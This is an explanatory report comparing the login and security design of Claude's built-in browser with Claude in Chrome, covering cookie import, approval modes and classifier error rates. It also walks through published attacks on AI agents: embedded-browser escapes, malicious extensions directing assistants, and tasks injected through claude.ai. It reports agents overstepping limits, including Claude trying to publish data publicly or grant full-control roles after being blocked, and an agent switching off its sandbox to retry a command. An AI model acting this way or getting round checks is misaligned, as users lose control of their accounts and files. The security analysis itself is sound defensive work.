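Turning off import stops employees from copying 40 logins in a minute, but they can still sign in by hand and build up the same collection one site at a time. To keep Claude out of webmail altogether, a company has to add the webmail site to its list of blocked sites, which also stops Claude from using it in Chrome.

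### What it costs to stay separate

Someone who keeps the built-in browser separate has to sign in more often. They sign in once to each site Claude needs, even if the site is already open in Chrome, and again whenever a session expires. Many sites treat an unfamiliar browser as a new device and ask for a one-time code. Claude can't handle every part of signing in, since Anthropic prohibits it from bypassing CAPTCHAs. If a session expires before a scheduled task runs overnight, Claude may get no further than the login page.

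Importing avoids most of these interruptions, but it isn't available for every browser:

| User's system | Could import from in August | Could import from by late November |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Chrome, Edge, Firefox | Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium, Firefox |
| Linux | Firefox | Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium, Firefox |
| Windows | Firefox | Firefox |

Safari users on a Mac and Chrome users on Windows can't import their logins, so they have to sign in to every site by hand. This is inconvenient, but it also prevents them from copying dozens of logins by accident.

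Some sites will reject a copied cookie. Chrome's new defence against cookie theft requires a secret key that the built-in browser wouldn't be able to use, so a copied login would probably stop working soon after import on sites that support the defence. These sites can't tell a user who copies their own login from a thief. Import will become less useful as more sites adopt the defence. OpenClaw, another agent that can now import cookies from Chrome and related browsers, could have the same problem.

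MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes frustrating logins in a separate browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. Some sites' security measures blocked the login. An Apple dashboard required a CAPTCHA, which the reviewer passed after several challenges. On other sites, the screen froze or the login panel never appeared. A site with a simple username and password worked well, and the reviewer stayed logged in to that site and Apple's. Claude's built-in browser may have less trouble because its traffic comes from the user's own computer and is less likely to look suspicious.

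After a few failed logins, a user may well go back to Claude in Chrome, where they are already signed in. They only have to change one setting, and Claude may switch to Chrome by itself if the built-in browser is unavailable. Anthropic also recommends Chrome for some of the most sensitive work, including updating a customer database and working through an inbox. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also suggest Chrome when its Chrome extension can use an existing login.

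Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's own agent for office work, runs in a hidden tab of the user's Edge browser and uses the user's existing cookies and single sign-on. It has "exactly the same access to sites that you have", so the user doesn't have to log in again, but nothing separates the agent's browsing from the user's own.

Keeping Claude's browser separate takes little effort for a site that has its own password and that Claude visits once a month. It takes much more for someone who works in email and a dozen company systems. That person has the most to gain from the separation but is also the most likely to give up and use Chrome.

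### Anthropic's advice and the tasks it advertises

Anthropic's advice to keep Claude away from sensitive information conflicts with the tasks it advertises for both the built-in browser and Claude in Chrome. A vendor portal may contain contracts and bank details, and the figures on a sales dashboard are probably sensitive. A user could follow the advice by choosing portals and dashboards that hold little sensitive information, but Anthropic doesn't make that distinction when it promotes these uses.

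The import list is even harder to reconcile with the advice, because Anthropic selects the user's bank by default but warns on the same help page against using the browser for financial accounts.

Anthropic's guides are also inconsistent about what Claude can do with a bank login. According to the safety guide, Claude asks for permission before opening a financial site. But a troubleshooting page for the extension lists banking among the categories Anthropic may block by default. If the block applied, importing a bank's cookie would serve no purpose.

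Anthropic holds users responsible for everything Claude does for them through the extension, including sending messages, making purchases and changing data. This gives users a practical reason to take the cautious advice seriously.

### Other ways to handle a login

Keeping a password from an agent is useful because a password usually outlasts any one session, and many people use the same one on several sites. But an agent that is already logged in can do damage without the password, and to limit that damage, something outside the agent has to restrict the account. The table shows which designs withhold the password and which restrict the account.

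| Design | Keeps the user's password from the agent | Sets fixed limits on what the agent can do in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in by hand in Claude's built-in browser | Not documented | No |
| Cookie import | Yes | No |
| 1Password for Claude | Yes | No |
| Logged-out browsing | Yes, because nobody logs in | Yes, because the agent has no account to use |
| ChatGPT Work's sign-in form | Yes | No |
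| Connector with limited permissions | Yes | Yes |
| Dedicated low-privilege account | Yes, because the agent's account has its own | Yes |

The designs without fixed limits rely on safeguards such as Claude's action classifier, which can miss a harmful action.

#### 1Password for Claude

1Password, a password manager, became available for Claude on 16 July 2026, according to MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026). When Claude reaches a login page, it requests a login from 1Password and can include a short reason. The 1Password app shows the user which saved login Claude requested, and the user can approve it, choose another or refuse.

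According to 1Password's security guide, Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the username, password and any one-time code. 1Password then submits the form and checks that it went through. If it didn't, 1Password erases what it filled in before Claude looks at the page again. Claude learns the name of the saved login and the username, but not the password or code.

1Password fills in a login only on a page that matches the website saved with it, so it doesn't fill in the login on a fake page at a different address. It also hides its buttons while Claude controls a tab, to stop Claude from using them to reach other passwords. Its designers assumed that any extension in the browser might try to contact it, and every request must include cryptographic proof that it belongs to an approved Claude session. Claude in Chrome lacked this kind of check when other extensions were able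 to send it commands.

The protection ends once Claude is logged in. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts and leaves Claude's behaviour on the site to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says access "ends when the task is complete", but this means access to the saved login. The site's session cookie normally stays in the browser until it expires or someone logs out.

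1Password for Claude also requires Claude in Chrome and a Mac. Anthropic's guide to the built-in browser doesn't mention the integration. 1Password warns that the integration doesn't support passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on a device, and that "Sign in with Google" may not work.

A user who wants both a hidden password and a separate browser could install the two extensions in a separate Chrome profile. In their everyday profile, 1Password would ask before giving Claude a new login, but Claude could still use the accounts already open there.

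#### Logged-out browsing

OpenAI's Atlas browser had a logged-out mode for its agent, but OpenAI shut Atlas down in August 2026, according to eWeek. OpenAI had also tried a stricter version in ChatGPT Work. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said the cloud browser worked only on public pages. It couldn't sign in, use a password manager or make a payment, and a task stopped if a site required any of these.

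The browser could still check whether a restaurant had a table, compare products or request quotes through public forms. Because it wasn't signed in to any accounts, a hostile page couldn't use it to read the user's webmail or spend money from a shopping account. But an attacker might have got ChatGPT to put private information from a connected app into a public form.

Claude's built-in browser also starts logged out, but the user can add a login at any time. OpenAI's July rule was safer because users couldn't make exceptions. But it also ruled out much of the office work that people want an agent to do, and OpenAI dropped it on 25 August.

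#### ChatGPT Work's sign-in form

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* explains how logins have worked in the cloud browser since then. ChatGPT pauses at login pages. A separate model checks where the password would go and whether the page looks like phishing, and the user can inspect the address. The user then enters the password in a secure form, which sends it directly to the cloud browser. OpenAI says that ChatGPT never sees the password and that it doesn't store it.

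Like Claude's built-in browser, the cloud browser stays logged in for later tasks, so ChatGPT can use the account again without asking for the password. Notebookcheck considers this a bigger concern than the password itself. By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses a new site, and the user has to confirm each booking or payment. These checks may prevent some harmful actions, but the site still gives ChatGPT full access to the user's account.

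OpenAI explains more clearly than Anthropic how to remove a login. Users can go to their settings and clear the data for a single site, which logs ChatGPT out of that site without affecting other logins. However, the cookies are stored on OpenAI's computers, and the browser can keep using them after the user turns off their own machine.

#### Connectors with limited permissions

With a connector, the user signs in to the service and permits Claude to take certain kinds of action. In June, Anthropic (2026) added a Microsoft 365 connector to the version of its desktop app that companies run through other cloud providers. By default, the connector requests read-only access. If a hostile email leads Claude to try to send a message with that access, Microsoft's servers should reject the request.

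In July, Anthropic's standard Microsoft 365 connector gained tools for sending email and changing files. Staff can use them only after an administrator approves the wider permissions in Microsoft's system and the company turns the tools on in Claude. Since May, Enterprise administrators have been able to choose which connector tools each role can use.

On 5 November Anthropic introduced Personal Finance, a beta that lets subscribers in the United States link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. Anthropic describes it as a way to see balances and ask questions about spending, and its release note doesn't mention moving money. A subscriber who only wants to know what they spent last month can therefore avoid giving the browser a bank login.

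Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, though, and many of the portals and dashboards that the built-in browser was meant to open have no connector.

#### A dedicated low-privilege account

For those sites, a company can create an account just for Claude. On an analytics service, for example, the account might let Claude view reports but not change settings or download customer records. An employee signs in to the account by hand in the built-in browser. Even if Claude follows instructions from a hostile page, the analytics service will block anything the account isn't allowed to do.

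Giving Claude a separate, restricted account makes saved logins less dangerous. If the account can only view reports, a login that lasts for months still won't let Claude do anything else. The service's activity log will also show which actions were Claude's. Anthropic's guides don't suggest such an account, though they do recommend a separate browser profile without sensitive accounts. The account needs its own password, because an employee who opens it through their usual single sign-on may also give Claude access to their other systems. A cookie import would also bypass the restriction if it copied the employee's own login.

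Some sites don't offer restricted accounts, and others charge for each additional user. Personal email services rarely offer restricted accounts, but a user can get some of the benefit by setting up a second mailbox, automatically forwarding messages from suppliers to it, and signing Claude in only there. Password-reset links for the user's other accounts would still go to the main mailbox, which Claude couldn't open.

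## What separation changes when Claude makes a mistake

Suppose a user asks Claude to change a customer's delivery address in the company's sales database. Two customers have the same surname, and Claude edits the wrong record, so the next parcel goes to the wrong house. The probes that look for planted instructions won't catch this mistake, because nobody planted any.

Claude can make other mistakes on a website. It might submit an expenses form that the user only wanted filled in, or write to a customer from the user's personal email account. While correcting an address, it might also merge two records that look like duplicates, which the user didn't ask it to do.

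A separate browser protects the user less from these mistakes than from attacks. An attacker looks for the most valuable account within reach, so each account that Claude's browser isn't logged in to is one fewer target. Mistakes usually happen on the site where the user sent Claude to work, and Claude needs access to that site in either browser.

### What a separate browser protects

In Chrome, Claude may work on a page that the user already has open. If Claude leaves a page where the user has half-written a reply, the text may be lost. Claude can also close a tab the user still needs. The built-in browser prevents this because it "doesn't touch your tabs or logins", according to Anthropic.

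The separation doesn't extend to work that a site stores on its servers. If the user has a shared spreadsheet open in Chrome and Claude sorts it in the built-in browser, the rows move in Chrome too. Some sites keep whichever version someone saved last, so a user who edits a customer record in Chrome while Claude edits it in the built-in browser could overwrite Claude's changes or lose their own without noticing.

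Separation can prevent Claude from using the wrong account. Many people are signed in to both a work and a personal account with the same email provider, and Claude could pick either in Chrome. If the user signs in only to the work account in the built-in browser, Claude can't send anything from the personal one. But importing cookies may sign the built-in browser in to both accounts.

Once Claude is in the right account, it can do the same damage there in either browser. The site also records Claude's changes as the user's. The sales database's activity log will show that the user changed the address, from the user's own computer. A company can keep a second record by sending Cowork's events, including Claude's actions and people's approval decisions, to its monitoring software. Anthropic warns that this doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

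### When Claude looks for another way

Separation helps more when Claude meets an obstacle and tries to get around it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two such cases. In one, inside the company, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. An automatic check stopped both actions.

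Something similar could happen in a browser. If a dashboard won't load, Claude might search the user's webmail for an emailed copy of the figures. In Chrome, it would probably be able to open the webmail, but in a built-in browser with no email login, it would have to stop or ask.

Newer models may do this less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is less prone to breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Fable 5.2, which people can use in Cowork, has the same underlying model. But later models may not keep this improvement, so it is safer to leave out logins that Claude doesn't need.

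### The three approval modes

Users can also have Claude's actions checked before they take effect. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three modes, which apply in both browsers. Anthropic has renamed two of them since the extension's early days.

| Mode | Earlier name | What happens before Claude acts on a website |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | The user allows or denies the action |
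| Automatically approve | None | The action classifier checks the action and can block it |
| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | Nothing checks the action |

In manual mode, a user of the Chrome side panel can allow a single action or all actions on the website where Claude is working. Allowing all actions saves a lot of clicking, but Claude then stops asking permission for most actions on the site where it is most likely to make a mistake.

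In every mode, Anthropic requires Claude to ask before certain actions, including entering potentially sensitive information, granting authorisations and permanently deleting emails, files or messages. The list doesn't include changing a customer's address, submitting a form or sending a message. Overwriting an address can permanently erase the old one, unless the site keeps a history.

Connectors offer finer control than the browser. Anthropic is gradually introducing an "Always ask" setting for individual connector tools, such as the one that sends email. With this setting on, Claude is meant to ask each time it uses the tool, even in the mode that skips approvals. In the browser, Claude sends email by clicking a button like any other, so there is no separate email tool to restrict. Someone who wants to approve every outgoing email is better off using the connector than webmail.

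### Which mode the built-in browser starts in

The approval mode belongs to the Cowork session, so the built-in browser has no starting mode of its own. Anthropic didn't name one in the help page it published when the browser launched on 26 August 2026.

That same month, Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Chrome. The side panel now starts in "Automatically approve", which Anthropic says uses the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code. Users can switch back to manual approval, and the panel saves their choice.

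Cowork sessions outside the panel changed later. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. The change was still reaching users in late November, including those on the Ultra plan. A new subscriber who gives Claude a web task in the desktop app will therefore probably start in automatic mode, though some accounts may still start in manual mode. People who last chose manual mode in an app keep it there.

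On Enterprise plans, new tasks outside the Chrome side panel still start in "Manually approve" by default, so employees approve Claude's actions on tasks they start in the desktop app. They don't by default for tasks started in the panel, which runs in a browser where they are logged in to their own accounts. Panel users are likely to be looking at the page, though, and administrators can make the panel start in manual mode too.

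### How often the automatic check is wrong

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published error rates for the action classifier on ordinary mistakes in a browser. The closest figures are from Anthropic's March 2026 test of the classifier in Claude Code.

The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' everyday work.

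The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. The quick judgement alone missed only 6.6 percent of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5 percent of the everyday ones. The second step removed most of the false alarms but let more harmful actions through.

At a 0.4 percent false-alarm rate, a task with 100 actions that need checking has about a one in three chance of at least one needless block, if the errors are independent. When blocked, Claude usually tries another way. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

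In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Similarly, if a user asked Claude to "get my March expenses ready" on a website, the classifier could treat the request as permission to submit the form, even though the user may want to check it before it goes to their manager.

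The mix-up between the two customers is even harder to catch, because the user did ask Claude to edit an address. In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not the material Claude had read. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier therefore couldn't determine whether Claude had looked up a job's name or made it up.

The text of a programming command usually shows what it will do, while a click on a web page could save a draft or send it. In a browser, the classifier also receives the latest screenshot, which may help it distinguish the two buttons. It still can't determine which customer the user meant unless the request or the page makes that clear. The published rates can't be applied to browser work because the classifier receives different information and evaluates different actions.

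Auto mode did much worse on a harder test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment that deliberately placed things Claude was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't. Across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81 percent of those that exceeded Claude's permission and blocked 19.8 percent of the harmless ones. The cases were much more ambiguous than everyday work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. But browser work can be similarly ambiguous, such as when Claude has to edit one customer in a list of similar names, each with its own "Edit" button.

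### How carefully people check

Manual approval works only if the user refuses dangerous requests. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. The study mentioned earlier is better evidence, because only 13.6 percent of its paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

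Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode's check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers refused just six that auto mode allowed. They also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If Claude asks before every click, a single long web form could produce that many requests.

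The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than an employee whose name goes on the form. The commands were also plainly dangerous, so the study shows little about subtler errors, such as editing the wrong customer's record, which a person who knows the customers might catch more easily than a classifier.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Claude did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions and would presumably be much lower across all sessions.

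People seem to look harder at plans than at single actions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans but only 3 percent of permission requests. Some users who reject a plan may just prefer a different approach, but they are at least reading it. In its older side panel, Claude in Chrome showed users a plan before starting. Anthropic dropped this step from the Cowork panel, where manual mode asks about each action instead.

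A user can create a similar checkpoint by asking Claude to fill in the form and stop before submitting it. The user then checks one finished page, which is probably a better use of their attention than approving fifty clicks. This depends on Claude following the instruction, but the instruction also gives the classifier a clear statement of what the user hasn't agreed to.

Anthropic advises users to switch from auto mode to manual approval when a task involves sensitive accounts, an unfamiliar site or actions that are hard to undo. It doesn't consider auto mode a replacement for careful human review of tasks with serious consequences.

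### Work that nobody is watching

Users are likely to watch Claude less closely in the built-in browser than in Claude in Chrome. With Claude in Chrome, the user is often looking at the page and may see Claude open the wrong customer's record in time to stop it. Anthropic promotes the built-in browser for work the user hands over, so the user may be writing a report or directing the task from a phone, and may not look at the side panel until Claude has finished.

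The built-in browser can limit which accounts a mistake reaches, but it can also make the mistake more likely to go unnoticed. That hardly matters when a task only gathers public information, because the user can check the result afterwards. When a task changes records in a shared database, a user who watches Claude in Chrome might be safer than one who hands the work to a separate browser and leaves. No published study appears to have compared how closely people watch Claude in each browser.

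Manual approval doesn't work well when the user hands a task over to Claude. Claude has to wait whenever it needs an answer, and the user may return to a string of requests and click through them to get the task moving again. The automatic mode avoids the waiting, which is probably one reason Anthropic made it the default.

Scheduled tasks run with almost no supervision. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, each run is a separate Cowork session and can start while the user's computer is off. A task that needs the built-in browser still requires the desktop app to be open, but the user doesn't have to be there. If Claude updates the wrong customer's record in a weekly task, it may repeat the mistake every week until someone reads the results.

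Each scheduled task can have its own approval mode, which a company's choice of starting mode doesn't affect. An administrator who wants more manual approval therefore has to deal with scheduled tasks separately.

Anthropic advises users to start with low-risk tasks such as summaries and to check the output after every run. It warns against scheduling anything that uses sensitive files, sends messages, makes purchases or is otherwise difficult to undo. Collecting invoices can fit this advice if Claude only reads and saves them, but not if it also pays them or answers suppliers' questions.

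Anthropic enforces one such limit itself by preventing scheduled tasks from using accounts linked through its Personal Finance feature. Its scheduling guide mentions no similar rule for accounts in the built-in browser. A user who wants that limit has to stay signed out of those accounts in the browser.

### Who is responsible

As with the extension, Anthropic's terms make the user responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf in Cowork, including scheduled tasks. The terms make no exception for actions that the automatic check allowed. If Claude changes the wrong customer's address while the user is asleep, the user is as responsible as if they had approved the edit.

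Users must follow each website's rules, including any restrictions on automated access. A site that bans automated use could suspend the user's account for something Claude did there, whichever browser Claude used.

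## September to November 2026: security flaws in embedded browsers and the desktop app

Anthropic built Cowork's browser into the Claude desktop app, which can also open the user's files. A malicious page that escapes the browser may therefore reach data outside the user's website accounts, such as those files. In autumn 2026, the security company Forever Security published research on browsers embedded in desktop programs and on ways the user's ordinary browser can send commands to an agent.

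Forever sells software that monitors AI agents on company computers. In *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, Cornelißen (2026) calls Forever's report on embedded browsers partly an advertisement but finds its technical details clearly documented.

### EMBRACE: pages that could read the whole disk

On 29 October 2026, Forever published details of flaws in the browsers embedded in five programming tools, including Claude Desktop. It named the pattern EMBRACE, for an embedded browser that is trusted as if it were a real one.

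Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, lists three rules that ordinary browsers enforce because browsers treat every page as hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a page opened from the disk can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. The makers of the five tools had relaxed their browsers' restrictions so that the AI could preview a project on the computer or read what a tab was showing. In each tool, Forever got past one of the three rules.

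| Tool | What a page could do | Status at the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | Fixed on 13 October |
| OpenAI's Codex | Read any file | Not fixed |
| Microsoft's VS Code | Read any file | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Read any file | No fixed version announced |

The attack on Claude Desktop starts with a programming project that looks like a dull financial report. A developer asks Claude to set it up, and Claude offers a link to a web page stored in the project. When the developer clicks the link, the page opens in the embedded browser and can read the disk. Claude Desktop restricted such pages to the project's folder, but the restriction didn't cover scripts that a page ran in the background.

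On Forever's test computer, the attack collected keys for logging in to other machines, files where programmers keep passwords, and access tokens for a software library, then sent them to an outside server. Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) adds that a real attacker could also take the session databases of the installed browsers.

Those databases hold the logins that a separate browser is supposed to keep out of reach. Chrome encrypts its stored cookies on a Mac, so a thief would also need the key, but Firefox leaves its cookies unencrypted. A page in the embedded browser could therefore have taken logins from the user's own browser without Claude opening that browser.

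Claude's safeguards would do little after the click, because the page's own code reads the files and Claude takes no action that the action classifier could check.

### Which browser in Claude Desktop had the flaw

Claude Desktop contains both Cowork's built-in browser and Claude Code's, and it's unclear from the published accounts of EMBRACE which one Forever tested. The evidence points to Claude Code. According to Anthropic's manual for that part of the app, clicking a web page's path in the chat opens the page in Claude Code's browser, and project files don't need the approval that outside sites do. This closely matches Forever's scenario.

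The dates are consistent with this too. Anthropic added a browser for outside sites to Claude Code in the week of 6 to 10 July (Anthropic, 2026), and Forever reported the flaw on 23 July. Cowork's built-in browser came out more than a month later.

If the two browsers share code, Cowork's may have had the same flaw at launch, but nobody appears to have published a test. Anthropic's announcement of the Cowork browser mentions only websites. Forever describes a stranger's file opening from the user's own disk, which would not happen to someone who uses the browser only for websites.

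Companies couldn't have relied on their website controls to stop the attack in Claude Code, because the setting that blocks all external sites still allows previews of local files. Anthropic restricts previews of files on a remote machine more tightly. They load nothing from the web, and administrators can stop them from running scripts.

### What Anthropic and the other companies did

Anthropic declined Forever's report because the app asks developers whether they trust a project folder before they work in it. Microsoft declined the report on VS Code for the same reason. Forever's researcher Gal Weizman told Zorz that everyone agrees to the prompt because the tools are unusable otherwise, and that it "provides zero protection to the user".

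The companies have a point, because a developer who trusts a hostile project may well end up running its code anyway. But Claude Desktop was supposed to limit the page to the project's folder, so a developer who trusted that folder had no reason to think they were also exposing the rest of the disk. Anthropic did accept a matching report that another company, Noma Security, filed on 24 July.

It's less clear whether Anthropic has fixed the flaw. Forever named only Codex and VS Code as still unfixed, which suggests Anthropic has fixed it. But Cornelißen reports that neither Forever nor Anthropic said which version contains the fix, and that the public release notes for Claude Desktop don't mention one. Anthropic didn't answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. Users who update the app can't check whether their version has the fix.

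OpenAI never replied to Forever, though it told The Register that it knew about the problem in Codex and was working on a solution.

### Why embedded browsers are harder to contain

An ordinary browser rarely needs to let a page use other parts of the computer, but this is useful in an agent's browser because the agent may have to preview a page it has just written or pass something from a tab into the conversation. Each of these features needs an exception to the usual rules, and a mistake in the exception can expose whatever else the program can reach. An embedded browser in a programming tool is also closer to the user's files, the command line and the agent than an ordinary browser is.

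Similar mistakes had turned up elsewhere. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several browsers with AI agents, including some attacks that leaked data from one site to another. The security firm blames inadequate isolation and compares the attacks to cross-site scripting and other old web vulnerabilities.

In the Cursor attack, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the developer approved it by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, so the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. A sandbox that an agent can switch off is only as reliable as the agent's judgement. The attack didn't work with every model.

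The Copilot flaw would be serious in any browser where people log in to websites. A page could make the address bar show GitHub's login address while displaying a fake form, and the agent received the same false address. Forever did not report this flaw in Claude Desktop. But anyone who types a password into Cowork's side panel relies on the address shown there, and Claude relies on it to check that it is on the right site.

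Cornelißen recommends signing in to sites in a regular browser instead. A Cowork user can do that and then import the cookie, but this gives Claude access to their full account rather than a restricted one.

### One extension that could direct five AI assistants

In September, Forever reported that a single extension could take control of AI assistants in five Chromium-based products: Google's Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Ofonagoro (2026) calls the finding BragJack in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*.

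All five have the same basic design. One part runs in the browser, where it can see pages and act on them, and a model on the company's servers chooses its actions. The browser part accepts commands from one trusted website. As in ClaudeBleed, Forever's extension put its own code into that site and sent commands from there. The extension needed only two common permissions.

The attacker gained different powers in each product. In Comet, the extension could direct the agent, read files on the computer and see the user's browsing history. The Chrome case was the camera and microphone flaw that Google had already fixed in January. In Claude in Chrome, the extension could do none of the other things Forever tested for, but it could direct the agent, which is still serious in a browser where the user is logged in to many accounts.

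The Hacker News reports that the findings are demonstrations, not attacks seen in use, and that each requires the user to have the attacker's extension installed. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Edge on 2 July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude are based on Forever's own account and have no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Forever says Anthropic paid it $600, the smallest of the five rewards. Google and Perplexity each paid $7,000.

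Using Cowork's built-in browser prevents this attack only if the user also removes Claude in Chrome or keeps it in a profile with no other extensions. Choosing the built-in browser in the settings isn't enough, because the attacker's extension can still send commands to Claude in Chrome.

### Orders sent through claude.ai

A user's ordinary browser may be able to send Claude commands even if they have never installed Claude in Chrome. Forever's November report concerns Dispatch, which lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, where Claude can run commands on the computer. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, though the website showed no link to the feature. A browser extension that could run code on claude.ai could therefore send tasks to Claude Desktop in the user's name.

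In Forever's test, the extension asked Claude to install an unfamiliar software package. Claude hesitated, then went ahead after a reassuring follow-up message written as if by the user. Claude's requests for approval appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, so the extension approved them itself. The package only opened the Calculator, but other code could have stolen files or installed a backdoor.

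According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the attack works only if the user is signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, with Dispatch turned on, the computer awake and the app open. An attacker could also take over an extension that was legitimate when the user installed it, through a bad update or a security flaw. The researchers reported no real-world attacks.

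Forever ran the test on one computer. It says an extension on someone's home computer could also reach their work laptop if they use the same personal Claude account on both, but it hasn't demonstrated this. Anthropic doesn't offer Dispatch on Team or Enterprise plans, so a company could be exposed through a personal account it doesn't manage. Forever says it has seen such accounts with Dispatch enabled on its customers' work computers.

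Anthropic accepted the report as valid on 19 May, five days after Forever sent it, and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found internally. According to Forever, Anthropic said on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch and was aiming for the end of the month. In early November Forever said the attack still worked. According to Anthropic's help page, updated a few days earlier, Dispatch was closed to new users but existing ones "can keep using it for now".

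### What this means for the built-in browser

Retiring Dispatch may not stop the attack. Weizman writes that extensions can also carry it out through Cowork sessions and through Remote Control, which lets people continue a Claude Code session from another device. Forever hasn't published a test of either and plans a follow-up.

If Weizman is right, a malicious extension in someone's everyday browser could use accounts they have signed in to only in the built-in browser, because Anthropic lets people direct the built-in browser from the web while the desktop app is open. For example, the extension could take control of claude.ai, start a Cowork session and tell Claude to place an order through a supplier's portal where the built-in browser is already logged in.

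Most of Claude's safeguards would offer little protection here because, as with ShadowPrompt, the instructions appear to come from the user. If they told Claude to order goods, the order would match what the user seemed to ask for, so the action classifier would be unlikely to block it. The extension might also be able to answer Claude's requests for approval, as it did with Dispatch.

However, the damage could differ from that in the Dispatch test. Individual subscribers' new Cowork tasks have run on Anthropic's servers since October, so Claude would normally run code there instead of on the user's computer. The attacker could still try to use the built-in browser, the connected services and any folders the user has shared.

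Cowork users can reduce this risk by staying signed out of claude.ai in their everyday browser and giving Claude its tasks in the desktop app. If they need the website, they can open it in a browser profile with no other extensions. Forever recommends turning off Dispatch between devices and checking extensions' permissions. It also recommends monitoring what agents do on the computer, which is a service it sells.

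*PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Desktop. A single click on a crafted link could give the app instructions, which it followed before the user could read them. Depending on the app's configuration, an attacker could copy private conversations or run code. Information Security Buzz reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2321. eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that installing the app also sets up a communication link with several Chromium-based browsers without clearly telling the user.

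### Weighing the new risks against the old ones

The table compares the routes an attacker could use when such flaws exist, assuming that a user of the built-in browser has removed Claude in Chrome.

| Route | Claude in the user's own Chrome | Built-in browser |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile page gets Claude to use accounts open in Chrome | Possible | Prevented, except for logins the user has imported |
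| Another extension gives orders to Claude in Chrome | Possible | Prevented |
| Another extension gives orders through claude.ai | Possible | Possible |
| A page escapes the embedded browser and reads files | Doesn't apply to pages opened in Chrome | Possible in principle; not shown in Cowork's browser |

The last row describes the main risk the built-in browser adds. Most of the app's other weak points predate the browser, because Cowork had already run in the desktop app for months. Since August, Cowork has also been able to open third-party websites inside the app, as Claude Code has since July.

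A successful escape could do more harm than the misuse of one account, since the user's files may include tax returns, contracts and saved passwords. But the only such flaw that Forever reported in Claude Desktop required the user to open a file from a hostile project. Attacks on Claude in Chrome have been easier to set up. ShadowPrompt, for example, required only a visit to a malicious website. The built-in browser is therefore probably still safer for someone who uses Claude mainly to research unfamiliar websites. A programmer who often opens strangers' projects in the same app has more reason to worry about the embedded browser, and can preview those projects in an ordinary browser instead.
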